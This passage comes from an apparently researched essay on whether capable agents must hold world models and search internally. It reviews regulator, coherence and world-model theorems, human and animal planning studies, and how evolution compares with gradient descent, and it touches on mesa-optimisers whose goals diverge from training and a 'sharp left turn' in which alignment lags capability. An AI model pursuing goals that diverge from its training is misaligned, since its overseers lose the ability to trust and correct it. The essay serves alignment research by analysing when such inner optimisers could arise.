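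The theorem proves much less than the slogan suggests. It says only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state by a fixed rule. A bolt that keeps a door shut in every wind is an optimal regulator, and its rule is to stay shut whatever the wind, so by the theorem's definition it is a model of the wind. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that it takes some imagination to get the usual lesson from the theorem. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that other optimal regulators need not be models, though these would be needlessly complex. Yet they also concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

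*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, proves a version that applies to every good regulator, including those that see only part of their surroundings, by weakening what it means to have a model. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the model in this version is an outside observer's interpretation of the agent as having beliefs and updating them. The model may also be trivial, so the theorem also covers agents that seem to work without one. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance and, like it, leaves open what mechanism is inside the agent.

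### Coherence theorems

Coherence theorems start from an agent's preferences. The best known, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, is about lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It makes four assumptions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- A small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference.
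- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

So one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To see why, suppose that the best outcome is a holiday, the worst is nothing, and the agent is indifferent between a book and a 30% chance of the holiday. The holiday gets a utility of 1, nothing gets 0 and the book gets 0.3. By the fourth assumption, a 30% chance of the holiday can replace the book wherever it appears, so a 50% chance of the book is worth a 15% chance of the holiday. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the holiday, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its choices.

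We have some reason to expect capable agents to satisfy such assumptions, because an agent that would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A could lose money indefinitely. But the theorems prove only that a coherent agent behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility. If there are finitely many lotteries, a machine could store the right choice for every pair and satisfy the assumptions without calculating any utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that such theorems don't establish that an agent has learned anything about its environment. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

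### Adapting to known changes

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility function. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent learns what the change is and must decide well without retraining. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of the real environment. This model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's utility. The theorem holds for all but a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments.

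The proof recovers probabilities from the point at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a lawn is wet, and the lawn is wet 80% of the time. Now suppose someone keeps the lawn dry with probability 1 − q, and otherwise nothing changes. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8q, so "wet" is the better guess when 0.8q is above 0.5, which means q is above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch at q = 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%. The observer can then repeat the procedure with a sprinkler forced on. If the agent switches at a different value of q, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

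An imperfect agent's policy yields an approximate causal model. When the agent's regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these changes. The policy and the model therefore contain the same information.

The premise is demanding, since the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. The theorem also covers only tasks, such as classifying an image, in which the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the decision does affect them, such as finding a way through a building, but the tasks in their proof need no plan of action. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*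 (2026), which builds on their definition of an agent, assumes that agents make optimal use of their world models, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### Reading a world model from choices between goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is any rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction, over all goals up to depth n, by which its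 chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

To recover P, one offers the agent a bet. Ten times, the agent must return to state s and take action a, and each try counts as a success if it leads to s′. The agent's first action commits it to predicting either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes", and it achieves the goal only if its prediction is correct. One repeats the bet for k = 0, k = 1 and so on.

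Suppose P is 0.7. In ten tries, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. Dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for P. This estimate is rough, since the agent would also switch at 7 if P were 0.74, but a hundred tries would distinguish the two. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the less likely prediction as long as it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

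In general, if P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A bet on N tries has a depth of 2N + 1. For P = 0.5, where the bound is loosest, it gives these values:

| Goal depth (tries) | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 201 (100) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 (1,000) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

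Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. By this bound, an agent that achieves goals of depth 201 with only a tenth of the best possible chance reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. When P is 0 or 1 the bound is zero, so recovery is exact in a deterministic world. Rare events are harder to recover, because an error of 0.01 is small compared with a P of 0.5 but ten times as large as a P of 0.001. An agent can therefore meet the premises without learning about some unlikely transitions.

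Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. But the average error was low, and it fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. Doing well on average over long goals seems to be what matters, and that is more plausible for a real agent than the theorem's worst-case premise.

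The theorem doesn't cover myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must reach in the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's choices place no useful bound on any transition probability. The theorem also assumes competence at many goals, so it doesn't apply to specialists such as a chess program that can only try to win, however well it plays.

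### Specialists, randomness and memory

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and instead consider a specialist, a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If the environment has n states (here n is not a depth) and m actions, and every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, then learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

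With nine states and four actions, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, policies that choose an action from the current state alone. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of 262,144, or 18 bits. A full description of the same environment takes 288 separate probabilities. So a specialist must reflect something about its world, but possibly very little. Harwood and colleagues state that their result is not a claim about the form or implementation of the model.

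The 2025 theorem also assumed that the agent never randomises and that it sees the full state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" is right half the time, whatever P is, even if it knows nothing about the environment. To fail less often than that, an agent needs some knowledge of the environment.

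Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs memory, assuming only that it performs well on average over a set of bets. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a certain event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average success rate across the two is at least 44% lower than the best achievable rate.

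This result comes closer to a claim about internal structure, since it requires different memory states for the two histories, but it doesn't establish how the agent uses them. What an agent must remember also depends on the bets in the test, and Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions "never tested by the goals".

### A lookup table that meets the premises

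An agent can meet the conditions of these theorems by using a lookup table, without any internal search. On a two-by-two grid, for example, an agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. For any given depth there are finitely many goals, and the best next move depends only on the agent's cell and what remains of the goal. So a finite table can hold an optimal move for every case. An agent that looks up its moves in this table has a failure rate of zero. It also fits the definition of an agent in Richens and colleagues, which covers any rule that maps goals and histories to actions.

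The table implicitly contains a complete map of the grid. You can find out where moving right from A leads by looking up the first move for this goal: "either move up first, and later move right from A and land in B; or move down first, and later move right from A and land anywhere else". Moving right from A leads to B, so only the first option is achievable and the entry is "up". With four cells, four moves and four possible landing places, 64 such entries reveal the whole map. But the map is spread across many entries, and the agent reads only one at a time, so no single decision uses the map. The agent never compares two plans, though whoever filled in the table may well have searched for the best moves.

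The example refutes the claim that every capable agent must, as a matter of logic, search internally. But the design is impractical because the table would be too large. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Under the 2025 definition, the number of depth-two goals for even the four-cell grid has more than eleven billion digits, if different ways of writing the same goal are counted separately. The proof needs only a small subset of the goals, but a table for a realistic environment would still be enormous. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the related point that, once a table has enough entries, storing it takes a longer program than computing the same answers.

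An agent that doesn't use a table need not use search either. It can reach any cell on an open grid of any size by following the rule "if the target is to the right, move right; if it is to the left, move left; otherwise move up or down towards it". This rule is short, optimal for these simple goals and involves no comparison of routes, though it would fail in a maze.

### From having a model to searching with it

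Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The bets in the proof also require little planning. The difficult part is judging the odds. Once the agent has committed to a bet, it only has to keep returning to the same state, with no deadline.

No theorem that assumes only facts about an agent's behaviour can prove that the agent searches internally. A program that searches for the best move and a table that stores the same moves behave identically, so anything that follows from behaviour alone is true of both. A proof would need another premise, such as a limit on the agent's size or computing time, or a fact about how training works. The compression argument adds a premise about size, but the open grid shows that whether this premise leads to search depends on the task.

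The theorems lend some support to the argument from evolution. Much of what a search needs is the ability to predict what each option would lead to, and a sufficiently general agent must already contain the information to do this. If the information is stored in a form the agent can use while deciding, adding a search may be comparatively easy. The lookup table contains the information, but not in that form.

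Experiments would have to settle whether a brain or a trained network can do so. Researchers would have to find the agent's predictions about actions it has not yet taken, change them, and see whether its choice changes too. They have looked for such predictions in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Even a positive result would show only that the agent looks ahead, unless it also compared the predicted outcomes of different actions.

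## Evidence from psychology and neuroscience on internal search in humans and animals

The argument from evolution depends on human brains searching internally, not just containing the information a search would use. People behave as if they had goals, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser also requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Matthew Barnett wrote in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that by this definition "humans are clearly not mesa optimizers", because most of the optimisation people do is implicit.

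In the discussion below the essay, Barnett explained that he was thinking of ordinary actions such as walking around, looking for food and talking to others, not of someone listing the costs of every option in a spreadsheet. He suspected that the brain considers at most three or four alternatives for each action, so the choice depends mostly on the heuristics that propose them. He also saw little reason to think the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. A person looks like an optimiser from the outside, but Barnett expected a better description to replace this one once people understood how the brain makes decisions.

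Wei Dai replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched for a plan that served their aim. Another commenter gave the milder example of someone trying to get out of debt, and argued that a prisoner who plots an escape for one hour a day is nearly as great a risk as one who plots all day. Wei Dai also doubted that relying mostly on heuristics in the moment makes search unimportant. If each choice trains the heuristics that propose options next time, the stage that selects among options may matter most. Barnett allowed that some deliberation might meet the definition, but maintained that very little human optimisation is explicit.

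The two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree, because the 2019 definition doesn't specify how much of a system's behaviour must come from search. One of that paper's authors joined the discussion and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it. The first claim is harder to drop from the argument from evolution to internal search, because that argument is about search.

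### Habits and plans

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making a reward less desirable. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the method. An animal first learns to perform an action for a particular food. The experimenter then puts the animal off that food, for example by overfeeding it, and tests whether it still performs the action when no food arrives. After a little training, the animal performs the action less, so the prospect of the food must have been guiding it. After extensive training, it keeps performing the action even though it no longer wants the food.

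Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that can detect both kinds of control in the same person. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols, which led to one of two coloured screens, say green and blue. One symbol led to the green screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen otherwise, and the other symbol did the reverse. On either screen they chose again between two options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

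Habit learning and planning predict different behaviour after trials on which the first choice has its less common result. Suppose someone picks the "green" symbol, lands on blue and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to repeat the choice, because it ended in a reward. A planner, who uses a model of the task, becomes more likely to switch, because blue now looks better and the other symbol leads there more often. If the win raises the planner's estimated value of blue by 0.1, it raises the value of the "green" symbol by 0.03 and that of the "blue" symbol by 0.07.

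People used both habit and planning. In the best-fitting mixture, the median weight was 61% on habit learning and 39% on planning. Daw and colleagues found signs of habit in 14 of the 17 people and signs of planning in ten, seven of whom showed both. These proportions depend on the task. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original version gave people little incentive to plan, and a later version rewarded planning more. The task also provides stronger evidence for a world model than for search, because a person could produce the same pattern by following the rule "after a win that came by the unusual route, switch", without comparing the symbols.

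### How much people search

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human problem solving as a search through a space of possible situations, connected by the steps that lead from one to another. The space is usually far too large to explore fully, so people use heuristics to choose which steps to try. In means-ends analysis, for instance, a person looks for a difference between the present situation and the goal, and then for an action that would reduce it. If Newell and Simon are right, Barnett's observation that people rely mostly on heuristics isn't evidence against search, because good search depends on heuristics.

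Much of the evidence comes from chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations, and they searched no deeper than much weaker players. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes each. The stronger players considered fewer first moves and followed them further. Masters considered 3.2 first moves on average, which fits Barnett's guess, and examined about 58 positions. Good club players examined about as many positions but considered 6.5 first moves. Counting each side's moves separately, the masters looked 5.0 moves ahead on average and the weakest group looked 2.9 ahead.

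These totals are close to the few dozen possibilities that Vendrov thought people evaluate directly, but they depend on the position. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004) and found that strong masters searched much more, sometimes ten times as much as players in earlier studies. *Expertise in complex decision making*, by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, tested 22 players and supported de Groot's overall conclusions, though both strong and weaker players searched faster than those in older studies. These results are consistent with each other if experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position is complex and time allows.

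Players who think aloud may leave out much of what they do, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured search without relying on players' reports. They used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Their computer model scores positions by the patterns on the board and searches a tree of possible moves, repeatedly extending the most promising line of play and abandoning poor branches. The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 players, and it predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. Without the tree search, it did not predict people's choices well.

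The model also predicted how long players took to move and where they looked. In ten people whose eye movements the researchers tracked, the squares they looked at correlated with the squares the model visited in its search, at 0.54 on average. Response times and eye movements before a move provide evidence of search that the moves alone can't.

When 30 people practised over five sessions, their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a phone app. The estimated depths of four to six moves are probably too high, since players reported planning fewer moves ahead and the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version of the model that stops sooner gives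 lower depths, but they still increase with practice.

Beginners are a better test of the argument's first premise, that coping with new situations requires search, because they can't have stored good responses. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play board games that were almost all new to them, playing each game once. The best-fitting model simulates each available move and scores the resulting position by how far the move advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, without searching further ahead. In 37 of 41 games, it explained people's moves better than a model that searched about five moves deep and a model that moved at random.

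This search is modest, but it meets the 2019 definition because the model compares candidate moves against the goal of the game. If people do what the model does, they search when they meet something new, and looking one step ahead is often enough. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people can also look further ahead when a problem requires it. In its gem-collecting puzzle, their first plans extended about as far as each problem required, from one step to eight.

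Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, examined how people keep such searches manageable. They taught 46 volunteers to move between six states with two buttons, gaining or losing points on every move, and asked them to plan two to eight moves ahead. Eight moves give 256 possible sequences. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of people's choices, well above chance. A version that could stop its search early did better, and far outperformed a model of pure habit. People seemed to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, even if a larger gain lay beyond it. A model that included this pruning and an attraction to states that had previously yielded many points predicted 91% of choices.

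One group could prune without giving up points, because an equally good route always avoided the large loss. The other two groups gave up points by pruning, yet they pruned just as much. Of the 46 people, 40 were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than elsewhere. Huys and colleagues concluded that the pruning is a reflex rather than a product of planning. People did search, but a process that did not depend on their goal controlled where they stopped.

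### The case for simple heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further than Newell and Simon, arguing that people often do well because they ignore most of the available information. One of his heuristics, "take the best", is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. A person checks clues in order of reliability, perhaps starting with whether either city is a capital, and decides using the first one that separates them. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this on 20 real data sets and found it predicted new cases slightly better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. Regression had fitted accidental patterns in the data as well as real ones.

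Catching a high ball is another example. A fielder can run so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant, without calculating where it will land. This is control in Demski's sense, and the fielder doesn't compare routes. Experts may also choose without comparing much. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) used chess players to test a heuristic called Take-The-First, in which experts generate a few options that suit the situation and probably pick the first. Weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. A first idea is less reliable in tactics because that is where a player most needs to check what the opponent can do next.

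Gigerenzer's examples don't show that heuristics could replace search everywhere. The take-the-best heuristic works only if someone supplies the two options and the cues for comparing them, and the rule a fielder uses to catch a ball can't be used to plan a journey.

### Whether the brain represents an objective

Barnett's other doubt was about the objective. Daw and colleagues scanned participants' brains and looked at two regions whose activity tends to follow how much reward a person expects: the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Activity in both regions reflected habit learning and planning together, whereas the standard theory held that the striatum's signal came from habit learning alone. The striatum's signal reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning.

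The ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to contribute to planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used the four-in-a-row game to study planning difficulties in people with damage to this region. Such damage is stronger evidence that the region matters than brain scans, which show only that its activity correlates with value, but it doesn't establish that the region holds an objective.

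A value signal also differs somewhat from an objective. A chess program's objective is checkmate, and it scores positions to estimate its chances of getting there. The brain's value signals resemble those scores. Habits require them too, since a habit learner must track which actions have been rewarded, so finding them is no evidence of search. People's choices also depart from any single score. When volunteers in the study by Huys and colleagues had one move left in a certain state, they could gain 20 points or lose 20. They took the loss about 40% of the time, apparently because it led to a state from which they had often gone on to win a large reward.

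Whether such signals count as "explicit" depends on what the word means. Wei Dai asked why an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network should not qualify. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if it is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from the brain would be very difficult. By his standard, though, a brain could become an optimiser merely because neuroscientists got better at reading it. The evidence supports something weaker than the 2019 definition seems to describe. The brain scores options and these scores influence choice, but they come from several processes, and nobody has found a single objective behind them.

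### Rats that seem to look ahead

In rats, researchers can record something closer to a plan. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. A computer can work out where the rat is from the activity of many place cells at once. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, in the order they would if the rat were running along a path, which researchers call replay.

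In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded 103 to 250 active neurons at a time in four rats, in an arena two metres square with 36 food wells. Each rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, then return to a "home" well for more. The home well stayed the same all day. Sequences of place cell firing lasted about a tenth of a second and traced paths 40 to 199 centimetres long. Those that occurred away from home represented the home well unusually often, and matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials of each day, when every combination of starting point and home was new.

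Later work has made it less certain that these sequences are plans. In a maze where some arms gave shocks, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* found that most replay occurred at the reward site between trials, and very little where the rats had to choose. One rat twice replayed a path up the shock arm and then one up the safe arm, as if weighing alternatives, but on trials when it had no choice of arm. *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites an experiment in which replay was unrelated to the next choice and represented places where the animal had been rewarded before or that it had not visited recently.

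*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) explains replay as a memory process. In its computer model, each remembered experience brings back the context in which it occurred, and that context brings back further experiences. The model produces paths the animal has never taken and favours rewarded places, without calculating which path would be best. But replay may also support planning. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less.

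An experiment that altered replay and measured the effect on an animal's choice would help to show whether replay guides choice. According to *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, this has been difficult because an animal's intentions and history both affect what it replays. The rat evidence therefore supports look-ahead more strongly than it supports internal search, which would require the rat to compare paths. Rats may not need replay to find new routes. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus isn't working.

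### Ravens, apes and ants

Apes and ravens sometimes prepare for events hours away. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call report that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool out of the test room and brought it back later to get food, in some cases the next morning. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone. When the box was absent, the ravens usually chose the stone over other objects and used it once the box returned, even after a night's delay. They did much the same with a token that they could exchange for food.

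Critics replied that training had already linked the stone and the token with food, so the ravens might have preferred them without thinking about the future. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated an animal that learns only from such associations and reproduced the main results for ravens and apes. Choosing the right tool is therefore not enough to show that the animals planned, though the simulation doesn't rule it out. Nobody has an equivalent of the eye-movement evidence for these tests.

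Some animals are highly competent with no apparent search. A desert ant that has wandered about looking for food can walk almost straight home by a route it has never taken. Its nervous system tracks the directions and distances it has walked and uses them to maintain an estimate of the way back. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf attached stilts to ants' legs at the feeding site. The ants then walked well past the nest, as expected if they measured distance by their steps. An ant can thus solve a new instance of a problem by calculating one answer, without comparing routes. Unlike human skill, however, the ant's skill does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

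### How much of human success comes from search

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people have such a broad range of skills because they are unusually good at learning from one another, and so each generation inherits knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. On this view, people need not be much better at search than other animals. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a large set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

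The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the broader case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people there lived partly on a fern called nardoo, which they prepared in ways that made it safe. The explorers ate it without the full preparation and grew weaker, and most died. They were capable adults with every reason to search for a solution, but they lacked knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

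Chess players also inherit the results of other people's search. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, examined how long players in 76,562 games kept to known opening moves, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 such moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search", because many people worked it out over decades and a player can now learn it without repeating the work. A master may therefore play the opening very well while searching very little.

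Under the hypothesis, individual search explains less of human success, but people still search. Somebody had to find the opening moves, often by analysing positions, though people can also improve a practice by copying whichever version happens to work. The comparison with chimpanzees used two-year-old children, and adults plan much further ahead. Culture also helps people search by giving them tools such as maps and written calculations.

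The human case is therefore evidence that evolution can produce a mixture of internal search and heuristics. People do compare options when a problem is new or difficult enough to justify the effort, which supports the claim that an outer search can produce an inner one. But search takes effort, people also rely on many heuristics, and practice and culture keep reducing the need for search. Anyone who expects AI training to repeat what evolution did should expect a similar mixture, unless training differs from evolution in ways that make search less demanding or more useful.

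## Comparison of evolution with AI training

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a design in small steps, without foresight, according to how well it performs. Yudkowsky and Soares note this similarity in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their book's online supplement, but spend most of the essay on the differences. The argument from evolution needs more than this similarity, because evolution also produced organisms that don't plan, such as moss. Training would have to share the particular features of evolution that led to brains that plan.

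### What each process changes

Natural selection changes genomes. A genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain learns from experience, and the resulting behaviour affects how many copies of the genome survive. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. *natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes selection as acting on the brain's architecture, starting parameters and learning rules. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule, and people choose the architecture and starting parameters.

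Internal search is somewhat less likely in AI because training can build a good response directly into a network, while evolution can do that only for a limited number of reflexes and instincts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, because it can alter how a whole organism develops. Gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a fixed architecture, so it could not add any machinery that search needed and the architecture lacked. Developers could add it, and they tend to keep the architectures that perform best. Developers and gradient descent together are therefore more like evolution than gradient descent is alone.

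The two processes also differ greatly in how much information they take in. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, natural selection could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation of hominids, and all of it had to fit into three billion DNA bases. There are four kinds of base, so each holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent uses every batch of text to adjust billions or trillions of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome.

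More information makes search easier to build but also less necessary. The 2019 toy model shows both effects in its example with 100 situations, where any search has a fixed overhead of 600 bits. A training process with fewer than 600 bits cannot build a search. With 1,000 bits, search doubles the total for each situation, from 10 bits to 20. With 100,000 bits, tuning alone gives each situation 1,000 bits, and the best possible search adds only 19 more. If 1,000 bits are already enough for nearly perfect performance, the search would improve it very little. Evolution had much less information than gradient descent has, so search could help it more once it could build one.

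### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution's shortage of information is most severe in shaping brains, because it works only through a genome far too small to specify each connection. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs and 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the human brain at about 86 billion neurons. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion connections would fill about 450 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so the estimate in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) of a mismatch of at least a millionfold is reasonable.

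Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain with future AI in mind, concedes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the number of connections in a brain overstates how much it stores. For example, a hundred trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks it is safe to conclude that people learn almost everything they know within their lifetimes.

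A genome this small has to hold compact rules for growing a brain and adjusting it through experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* predicts that such rules should lead to efficient modules that a brain can reuse, instead of separate circuits for each task. Researchers have imitated the bottleneck by having a small network generate the connections of a larger one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), recurrent networks made this way did as well as directly trained ones on a memory test and on judging whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, though their connections were far more compressible. The paper suggests that the bottleneck may encourage networks to learn reusable patterns of activity. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) evolved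 a small set of rules for changing connections, so that the network learned within its own lifetime.

These experiments support the idea that a bottleneck favours compact general procedures, but none shows that those procedures are searches. They could also be learning rules or direct calculations. Insects also develop from small genomes, yet the desert ant's nervous system calculates the way home without comparing routes. So the bottleneck alone is not enough to produce planners, though it may have helped.

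Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel" and think it might favour mesa-optimisers, in line with their compression argument. They note that deep learning has no such funnel. One might return if an automated process designed network architectures, because the process would need a single policy for producing architectures that suited many problems. Without a funnel, internal search is less likely in AI than it was in animals. Gradient descent somewhat favours simplicity, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that natural selection favours it much more sharply. Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B consists mostly of an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact, with some deeper structures among them. They were describing models from 2024, and by August 2025 they thought newer ones were less shallow.

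### Time to think and variety of problems

A brain's activity can circulate for as long as a problem requires, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Llama's 126 layers perform about four successive operations each, which allows at most about 500 operations in a row for each token (a word or piece of a word). This limit makes an extended search within a single forward pass less likely.

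The limit largely disappears once a model writes out its reasoning, because each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can then propose a plan, find a fault in it and try another, using the text as memory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the limit still applies during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Networks may therefore have little opportunity to learn extended search until developers train them to reason at length. In this respect the difference between brains and AI has narrowed, which makes internal search more likely.

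According to the diversity argument, variety also favours internal search in AI. Human ancestors had to cope with their surroundings and each other, but the text used to train a language model covers a far wider range of subjects than any one life. However, prediction gives a network much more detailed feedback. The network receives a score for every token, whereas an animal looking for water learned that it had taken a bad route only at the end of the journey. Detailed feedback allows a network to learn good responses piece by piece. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to the animal's position, because the reward may depend on the outcome of a whole series of actions. If variety pushes training towards internal search, it should do so most when developers use reinforcement learning on many different long tasks.

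### Pope's case against the analogy

The remaining difference, learning within a lifetime, is central to an influential 2023 essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. He criticises the idea of a "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a sudden jump in which an AI becomes capable in many fields at once and its alignment fails to keep up. People who expect such a jump often cite humans as a precedent, because human abilities advanced rapidly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time after a very long period of slow biological change.

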